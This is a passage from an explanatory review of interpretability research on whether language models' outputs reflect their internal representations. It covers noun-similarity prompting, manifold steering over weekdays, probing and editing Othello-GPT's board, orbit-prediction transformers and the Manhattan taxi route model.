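They also compared each model's hidden states with the average similarities in the other seven models' hidden states, with FastText's word vectors (one fixed vector per word), and with BERT's vectors. The correlations below are averages over models, layers and contexts.

| Source of similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 |
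| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice did more than twice as well as FastText, using only the words the model printed. This is good evidence that a model's answers can reveal something about its internal organization. However, the correlation for forced choice, averaged over layers, ranged widely, from 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with vectors taken from the task prompt to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with vectors averaged over web sentences.

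Free association did much worse with the same models and nouns. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to how widely the answers spread. Forced choice makes the model compare every cue with every other noun, and yields up to 626 different answers per cue. Even if a model picked at random, two cues would share about 78 answers, so there is plenty of overlap to measure. In free association, the models repeated themselves and gave an average of only 22 different words per cue. Two loosely related cues often share none of these words, and then the matrix can't show whether "dog" is closer to "piano" or to "treaty".

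Free association is nearly as good as forced choice at finding the nouns closest to a cue in the hidden states. Of the five nearest nouns, forced choice recovered 20% on average and free association 18%. With the 200 nearest nouns, forced choice rose to 29%, whereas free association did best with five. Free association therefore gives a fair picture of a word's strongest associations but a poor one of the rest.

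### Most of the recovered structure is common to all the models

The highest correlation in the table, 0.74, required no prompting of the model being studied. The hidden states of the other seven models predict much of the eighth model's similarity structure. Prompting is most useful if it adds information specific to the model being prompted.

Schiekiera and colleagues tested this by predicting hidden-state similarities for nouns they had not used to fit the prediction. Using the other models, FastText and BERT, they explained 56.9% of the variation on average (R² = 0.569). Adding both kinds of answers raised the average R² to 0.587, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice.

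The gain is small compared with what forced choice predicts alone. Its correlation of 0.43 corresponds to an R² of about 0.18, but adding the answers to the other sources raised R² by only 0.018. So roughly nine-tenths of what the answers predict about the hidden states can also be predicted from the other sources, mostly from other models. This shared structure is unsurprising because the models learned from similar text, in which dogs and cats appear in similar sentences.

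One exception is Gemma-2-9B, for which adding the answers raised R² by 0.159 when the vectors came from web sentences. The answers also differ enough between models to identify which model gave them. A classifier given a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns was right 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. But these differences could come from each model's habits in choosing from lists rather than from how its hidden states arrange the nouns.

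Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational. They suggest changing or removing particular activations and checking whether the similarities in the answers shift as predicted.

### Why the match is not guaranteed

Two networks can give identical answers but have different internal similarities. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for simple networks with two layers of weights. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. If we multiply the first number in h by ten and divide the weights in W₂ that multiply it by ten, every output stays the same. But the first number now counts far more when hidden vectors are compared, so the similarity matrix changes. Braun and colleagues also arranged the hidden vectors of one network in the shape of an elephant without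 changing its outputs.

Similarity matrices can also mislead when one feature dominates for other reasons. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment in which two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed something simpler.

Braun and colleagues also found that requiring a network to keep working despite small random errors in its weights restores the link, because its internal similarities must then reflect the task. This may help explain why language models' answers and hidden states agree as well as they do, although the proof covers only much simpler networks.

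### Steering around the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) add the interventions that the study of nouns lacked. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the probability it gave to each day of the week. When the answer was Friday, the model gave most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday.

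For each of the seven answers, the researchers averaged the model's activations at layer 28 over all the questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They did the same with the output probabilities. Smooth curves and surfaces of this kind are called manifolds. Both curves were loops with the days of the week in order. Distances between days along one loop had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the other. For months, letters and people's ages, the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.999. Straight-line distances between the activations matched the outputs less well, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.89.

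To test whether the shape matters, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with successive points on a path from one day to another. When the path followed the loop, the most probable answer moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When it went straight across the middle, as ordinary steering does, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. Across the four topics, the straight path moved the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as following the shape did, by the researchers' measure.

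They also worked backward, choosing a path through the output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the internal loop much better than a straight line (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42). The search covered only part of the space in which they had fitted the loop, so this result is weaker evidence than an unrestricted search would have given.

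In another experiment, the model learned the structure from the prompt. The researchers placed unrelated words on a five-by-five grid and showed the model a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighboring squares. Distances in the activations again had a correlation of 0.99 with distances in the outputs. Steering could move the predictions along either axis of the grid without shifting them along the other. Because the grid was arbitrary, associations between those words in the training text can't explain the match.

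These results are the best evidence so far that the shape of a model's outputs can reveal the shape of its activations, and that the activations control the outputs. However, they depend on output probabilities, and an investigator with only the text would have to sample many answers to find the loop. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer network, where we would expect activations to correspond closely to the output.

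Wurgaft and colleagues chose topics whose structure they knew in advance and in which the answers are the concepts themselves. They leave open whether the method works for more abstract concepts, such as a tendency to flatter the user, or for quantities that a model computes while producing an answer but doesn't output.

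## Othello and planetary orbits: what correct predictions leave open

A network trained to predict moves in a board game outputs only moves, so even if it represents the board internally, its predictions may give little sign of it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), only on lists of moves from Othello games.

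Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

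### Legal moves with or without a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network may succeed either by maintaining an internal board or by exploiting surface statistics, meaning correlations between moves that happen to predict which squares are legal.

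To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another one without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the excluded games was still only 0.02%. It can't have been recalling those games, but it could have been using correlations that also hold after C5.

A better behavioral test compares a network's predictions after different orders of moves that lead to the same board. A network that relies on the board should make the same predictions each time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work in which a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games failed this test, predicting a move after one opening and rejecting it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games passed. Prompting can therefore distinguish between two networks that both usually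 play legal moves. But passing the test doesn't prove that a network represents the board, since it might track something simpler that also stays the same when the moves are reordered.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for a network with random weights. The error rate of nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, fell to 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. On the championship network, which had failed the reordering test, the best nonlinear probe still got 9.4% of squares wrong.

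The comparison with random weights partly guards against a probe that computes the board itself, because even a random network's activations carry some information about the moves. Van Duijn and colleagues still warn that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board.

Editing the board gives stronger evidence. For example, to change a white disc on E6 to black, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read that disc as black. They repeated the edit at five successive layers, because later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

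As with changing the stored carry in the adding program, the hypothesis predicted a specific new output, and the network produced it. The edit worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, cutting the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the legal moves for those boards from examples.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property, not because the network stored the board in a complicated form, as the failure had suggested. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

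The new labels suit the task because the network has to predict moves for black and white in turn, and the same rules work for both when discs are labeled "mine" and "yours". To see why the old labels failed, let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| About to move | Disc | m | p | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | black |
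| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | white |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

The color is the product of m and p, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bp + k. For the sum to be positive in both black rows, a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive, so their total, 2k, must be positive too. By the same reasoning, k must be negative for the sum to be negative in both white rows. Since k can't be both, no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. The model did represent the board, and the linear probes failed because researchers had guessed the wrong code.

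A linear probe is also much less able to compute the board on its own. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of the probe's accuracy could come from simpler information, using as a baseline the board as it would look if no disc ever changed color. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline's accuracy and perfect accuracy, so it reads the results of the flips as well as who placed each disc.

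Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by ordinary steering. Adding the "mine" direction for a square changed the opponent's disc to the player's and reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the average error from 2.73 to 0.02.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, confirmed the result and trained smaller networks. Even a one-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of a larger network. But editing the board representation in those activations did not change the one-layer network's moves as expected. Edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network also had no effect, although the probe was close to its most accurate there. The eight-layer network seems to use the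 board in its middle layers, after which the information remains readable but no longer affects its moves.

### How many local rules make a board

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues studied how individual neurons, the units inside a layer, contribute to the model's moves. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. The trees explained over 70% of the variation in response for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of the neurons detect a local pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed diagonally by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

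To test these descriptions, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move it allows. On squares away from the center, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the network had other ways to predict the move.

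Local rules also help build the model's representation of the board. In an example Singh and colleagues cite from earlier work, a neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores who owned those discs before, so it would sometimes be wrong by itself.

A network made of such rules can still have a model of the board. In Othello-GPT, many rules write to or read from a shared record of the squares, which is why changing one square in the record changes the predictions for the moves that depend on it. Without such a record, each rule would have to go directly from past moves to legal moves. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the record is more orderly than a list of separate facts. They could build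 the direction for a fact such as "C4 is mine" by combining a vector for the square with a vector for the owner, and the geometry of their probe matched the layout of the board.

The network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so simpler rules may be enough to predict the moves. But editing the internal board in these late positions still changed the predicted moves, with an average of 0.112 errors when compared with the legal moves on the edited board. The network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

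Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then used a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. The aligned activations had similarity scores from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. They consider this stronger evidence of an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

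That conclusion is doubtful, and the edits to Othello-GPT remain the better evidence. The aligned models were trained on only 20,000 games, and when those games were random, 27 to 38% of their predicted moves were still illegal. Models trained on the same sequences may also share structure unrelated to the board, such as a count of the moves played.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also answers other questions. The gravitational force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

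F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has made the same step from Kepler to Newton. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

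They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated solar systems, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the forces the network predicted. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they applied symbolic regression to predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

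Missing information about mass is unlikely to explain the failure. The path of a small planet hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it does, so no network could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in both tests. In the first, they scaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. In the second, the training data included two known forces from every test orbit, so the network only had to account for distance.

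### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in some ways and not others when the data allow many. Unlike the other probes discussed so far, this one doesn't read activations. The test has five steps.

1. Choose a candidate world model, meaning a rule that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board.
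2. Create many small datasets in which an input's label depends only on its state. For Othello, there were 100 datasets of 100 examples, with a random label of 0 or 1 for each board.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Have every copy label the same set of new inputs.
5. Compare the labels that pairs of inputs receive across all the copies.

Suppose that move lists A and B lead to the same board and C leads to a different one. If a copy has never seen a label for A's board, it can't know the right one. But if it generalizes according to the board, it will give A and B the same label, whatever that is. A and C should match only by chance. This gives two scores:

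- respecting state: the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same label;
- distinguishing state: 1 minus the probability that two inputs with different states get the same label.

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The second score is needed because a network that gave every input the same label would get a perfect score on the first.

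For orbits, whose states are continuous, the labels were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The result barely changed when the researchers tested the copies on orbits that were partly included in the training data.

Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello transformer, which was larger than Othello-GPT and whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to play had not made the network's generalizations follow the board more closely. In four other kinds of network, learning to play raised the score for respecting state and lowered the score for distinguishing it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that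 these networks have only a weak bias toward the board.

Another of their experiments suggests that training on Othello did give the transformer useful information about the board. They trained networks to identify which color had more discs, and the transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The figures were 96.5% and 85.5% for identifying whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half.

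The random labels may also make the test too harsh. A network that represents each square separately would tend to give similar labels to boards that differ by only a disc or two. This is usually a sensible way to generalize, but it lowers the score for distinguishing states, so a network could score low and still represent the board.

### Boards with the same next moves

If the networks don't generalize according to the whole board, they may be using only part of it. Two different boards can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer's score for distinguishing such boards was 0.458, compared with 0.625 for boards that allow different moves. All five kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board that allowed the correct next moves.

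They infer that the networks often recover just "enough of" the board to find the next move. This is plausible, since training rewarded only finding the next move, but boards with the same legal moves may also look more alike in other ways. The next section, on a model of Manhattan's streets, discusses a later argument that grouping states by their legal next moves is reasonable.

The grouping is compatible with the nearly complete board state that Nanda and colleagues decoded from Othello-GPT. A network can represent the state of all 64 squares in its activations and still rely mainly on which moves are legal when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

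The inductive bias probe can't distinguish these possibilities because it is a behavioral test that compares outputs only after fine-tuning has changed the network. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach because an ordinary probe doesn't show which information the network uses and depends on guessing the right code. The inductive bias probe only requires knowing whether two inputs have the same state. But it measures what a network readily extends to new tasks, which is only indirect evidence of what the network contains.

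### Asking large language models for the force

Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the large commercial models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they gave the models a smaller test by prompting. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. They called the forces "outcomes" and did not say what the values measured. Most of the answers were poor across the five solar systems tested.

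The calculation is easy for anyone who recognizes the problem. Within one orbit the masses don't change, so the force is k/r², and a single known value is enough to find k. All three models can state Newton's law when asked. Their failure is therefore evidence that they did not apply the law to unlabeled numbers, but not that they lack it. The test also used only five orbits and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

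### Looking inside orbit models

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) describe Vafa and colleagues' result as showing that forces fail to emerge in the transformer's internal representations. Vafa and colleagues' experiments showed only that the transformer failed to predict forces after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues did look inside the network, starting with the vectors it assigns to coordinates.

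Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. A linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and its reconstruction of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that without a good map of positions, the network can't compute distances, let alone forces. But it predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must encode them precisely in some form. They acknowledge that the map might be nonlinear. As in Othello, the linear probe may have tested for the wrong encoding.

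Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each one could use. They probed the networks for the forces and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions visible | Forces (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to which network encoded forces more precisely.

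These labels go further than the evidence, because Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations to see whether the predictions would change. The task also makes it unsurprising that forces are readable in the second network. If the last two positions are rᵢ₋₁ and rᵢ, and the time between them is Δt, the next position is approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + (Δt)²a

where a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions has to supply the last term to predict the next one correctly, so it needs something equivalent to the force.

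### Applying a definition of a world model

Researchers can disagree about these cases because they mean different things by "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who gave the tic-tac-toe example, base their definition on what a network's activations contain. A world w, such as a game in progress, produces an input α(w), such as the list of moves. The first part of the network, f₁, turns this input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

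φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ describes the relevant state of the world, and g reads that state from the activations. Researchers must decide in advance what counts as a simple g, for example by requiring it to be linear. Otherwise g could compute the state itself rather than read it from the activations.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could read it from the input, which excludes cases like the carry probe. It is emergent if no equally simple function could read it from the output, and causal if its state determines some aspect of the output. In practice, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate matches and allow for local world models that work only in some situations.

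In Othello-GPT, φ gives the owner of each square and g is the linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty". The board representation is learned, because the probe recovers flips that the list of moves doesn't directly show. It is emergent, because different boards can have the same legal moves, so the output doesn't determine the board. The edits show that it is causal. It explains only part of the network's behavior, because the network uses shortcuts late in the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also describe it in these terms, and by their definition Othello-GPT has a world model. A probe can read the board from the one-layer network of Hazineh and colleagues, but that network fails the causal condition, at least under the edits they tried.

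The definition doesn't settle the case of Vafa and colleagues' orbit transformer, because a researcher must first choose what φ describes, which could reasonably be either an ellipse or a set of forces. The transformer predicted forces poorly after fine-tuning, which is evidence that it lacks a Newtonian model it can easily reuse. But a simple function might still be able to read forces, or the shape of an ellipse, from its deeper layers. Liu and colleagues found both kinds of information in their own networks, but those networks had different inputs and training, and only an intervention could show whether they meet the causal condition.

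## The Manhattan taxi model: bad routes from a good map

Two studies of the same network, which gives driving directions in Manhattan, reached nearly opposite conclusions about its internal map. Researchers examined the network's outputs in the first study and edited its activations in the second.

The first study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), is by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, some of whom later developed the inductive bias probe. They turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained transformers on routes through it. Each route is a line of text with an origin, a destination, a list of moves such as N, NE or SW, and a token that marks the end. The training data included no map or coordinates, and the transformers were trained only to predict the next token.

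One network was trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pickups and drop-offs, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on 91 million random walks. The random-walk model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did best overall. Nearly all of its top predictions were legal turns, and 99% of the routes it generated between new pairs of intersections were valid. A linear probe on its last layer also identified the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time.

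### Three tests of the map

Vafa and colleagues argued that a model's ability to make legal next moves is weak evidence that it has a map. Their example was a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up. They therefore devised tests that cover more than the next move.

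The compression test applies the reordering test from Othello to routes. A network should allow the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route, then checked whether every move in them had a probability above 1% after the second. The random-walk model passed for about half of the pairs, and the shortest-path model passed for 10%. In a companion test, the random-walk model almost perfectly distinguished routes that led to different places.

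The detour test replaces some of a model's moves with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When the researchers replaced 75% of moves with the legal move the model ranked lowest, the random-walk model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. The shortest-path model's share fell to zero, and it fell to 66% even when they replaced only 1% of moves.

For the reconstruction test, Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. An algorithm traced each route on the real map until it reached an illegal move. It then added a street in the stated direction, choosing the nearby endpoint that made the largest number of the following moves legal. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes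 at the same rate as the model's errors, and those routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) concluded that its transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". MIT's article on the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024), reported that the model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

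Vafa and colleagues define recovery by outputs. A network recovers a map if, after any route, it can generate exactly the continuations that the streets allow. The random-walk model fails by that definition, but whether it contains an accurate map is a separate question that depends on its activations. For this reason, Li and colleagues, whose definition of a world model the previous section applied to Othello, contrast their approach with that of Vafa and colleagues.

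### Moving the taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the activations of the same random-walk model. For each intersection, they computed a difference-in-means direction, which is the difference between the average activation at that intersection and the average across all intersections. At layer 18, comparing activations with these averages identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. This adds little to the original probe's result, which Vafa and colleagues had already reported and judged insufficient.

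The new evidence comes from editing the position. Suppose intersection X is one move west of the destination and intersection T is one move south of it. A taxi at X should go east, and a taxi at T should go north. Beckmann and colleagues sent the taxi to X and then changed the activation h at layer 11:

h → h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

where u(T) and u(X) are the directions for the two intersections. If the network uses its encoded position, it should now choose north. It made the predicted move in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8.0% with the directions of random intersections.

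The researchers had chosen the strength of the edit using those 200 scenes, so 93.0% may be slightly too high. But in a test on all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit succeeded more than half the time for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

A map also needs streets, and Beckmann and colleagues looked for them in two ways. In the steering test, they gave the network a prompt whose activations were averages over many rides, so the prompt described no particular route. They inserted the activation direction for one intersection, supplied a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, it was the direction for the correct next intersection. In the probing test, linear probes used the activations from ordinary rides to predict where each move would lead. They were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training,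 whose neighbors they could not have memorized.

The probes may still have computed part of the result rather than reading all of it from the network. The intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude, so a probe might learn roughly how far north a move north usually goes. The steering test is stronger evidence because the network itself has to find the next intersection.

The steering test can miss streets, though. As a smaller network trained, the share of streets for which the correct intersection ranked in the top five fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, even as the probes improved from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the artificial prompt became less suitable as the network changed how it used past positions. They treat success in the steering test as sufficient but not necessary evidence of streets.

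### How a wrong intersection wins

If the map is good, something else must cause the illegal moves. Each activation vector has 1,600 numbers, but the network has thousands of intersections to represent, so the intersections' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap is greater than the size of the vector requires, because 90% of the variation between intersections lies in 244 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbor's averages 48 degrees.

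The cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67. If the network writes the true position with strength s, the nearest wrong intersection therefore gets a score of about 0.67s. The wrong one wins if noise favors it by more than

s − 0.67s = 0.33s

The noise has to make up a gap of 165 at a strength of 500, but only about 83 at a strength of 250.

The position signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. This seldom happens in training, where the origin and destination are typically 9 moves apart, but in the reconstruction test they are typically 32 apart. The network also produces wandering routes, because it learned from random walks. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the reconstruction test, but 57.4% of the routes that left the map did so from such a state.

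Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations showed just before each one.

| State of the position signal | Share of illegal moves |
|---|---|
| An overlapping wrong intersection is strongest | 25% |
| The right intersection is strongest, but wrong ones still affect the move | 24% |
| The strongest intersection has little overlap with the right one | 29% |
| A signal to give up and stop is active, with high noise | 16% |
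| Other, mostly unlucky draws of very improbable moves | 6% |

Superposition most directly explains the first two rows, which account for about half of the illegal moves. The third row reflects a more general breakdown of the position signal. To test causation, the researchers weakened the signal and added noise in states where the network had located the taxi correctly, and the network began to make illegal moves.

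Vafa and colleagues' control ruled out random errors scattered through otherwise correct routes, but it didn't rule out this explanation. The network's errors cluster late in long routes, and many are moves that would be legal at another intersection. A driver with a perfect map who was wrong about the current corner would make the same kind of errors.

### Grouping intersections by their legal moves

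Many mix-ups do no immediate harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the network mistakes one intersection for another and both allow only north and east, its next move will still be legal. It can then use its record of recent positions to find the right intersection again.

There are 104 different sets of legal moves in the map. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for its own set than to the average for any other. This figure is somewhat inflated, because each intersection is included in its own set's average. By a stricter measure, 61% of intersections have the same legal moves as the intersection with the most similar direction.

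In the Othello study that used the inductive bias probe, similar grouping suggested that networks recover only enough of the board to find the next move. In the taxi model, the grouping exists alongside a nearly complete map and protects the network from some of its errors. Each description may be right at a different stage of training. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through 300,000 training steps. After 1,500 steps, the model represented the exact set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but they could reliably identify only 9% of intersections from its activations. By the end, they could identify 99.6%, and most of the grouping remained.

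### Supplying the right position

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every move and repeated all three tests.

| Test | Original | With position strengthened | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour routes completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
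| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The network could not have made this repair on its own, because the researchers tracked the taxi on the real map and supplied its position. The result shows that the network's map gives better directions once it has a clear position. The explanation is limited, though, since about three-quarters of the detour failures remained. The immediate cause of some of these is that the network stops at the wrong place, which it did on 10.7% of detour routes in a larger run.

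A failure on the compression test is supposed to mean that the network does not treat two routes as leading to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed. The errors arose later, in the continuations, so the test did not measure what its name suggests.

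A pair fails if any move in its 30 continuations falls below the threshold. At 85 moves each, the continuations contain 2,550 moves. A network that passed 99.97% of moves, with independent errors, would pass only about 47% of pairs. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model's score rose from 0.46 to 0.79, and the model could still distinguish different places almost perfectly.

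Vafa and colleagues also ran a version of the compression test by prompting large language models. They described the same possible seating arrangements for three people in two ways, and asked whether a further statement was consistent with each description. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement but scored only 0.21 for compression. Given the taxi result, that score is weak evidence that GPT-4 represented the two descriptions differently, because GPT-4 could also have made a mistake while checking the new statement.

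### What the behavioral tests got right

The tests did separate the networks with good maps from those with poor ones. Beckmann and colleagues measured the three original networks and two smaller ones that Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) had trained on the same random walks for *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*.

| Network | Intersections decodable | Position edit works | Streets, by probe | Legal routes | Detours completed |
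|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, extra objective | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

An intersection counts as decodable if the readout is right there at least 90% of the time, and the position edit counts as working at an intersection if it succeeds in more than half of the scenes for that intersection. The networks trained on shortest paths do far worse than the others on every measure in the table. Checking whether next moves were legal would not have revealed this, since all three original networks made legal moves nearly 100% of the time. The behavioral tests were therefore an improvement on that check, but it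 was a mistake to conclude from them that the best network's failures came from its map.

The figure of 12.7% understates what the shortest-path model encodes. In a separate experiment on that network, a trained probe read the taxi's position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the difference-in-means method. However, edits to the position succeeded in only 20.5% of scenes with the probe, compared with 35.5% with difference-in-means. The case that this network has a poor map therefore depends more on the weak results for edits and streets than on the decoding score.

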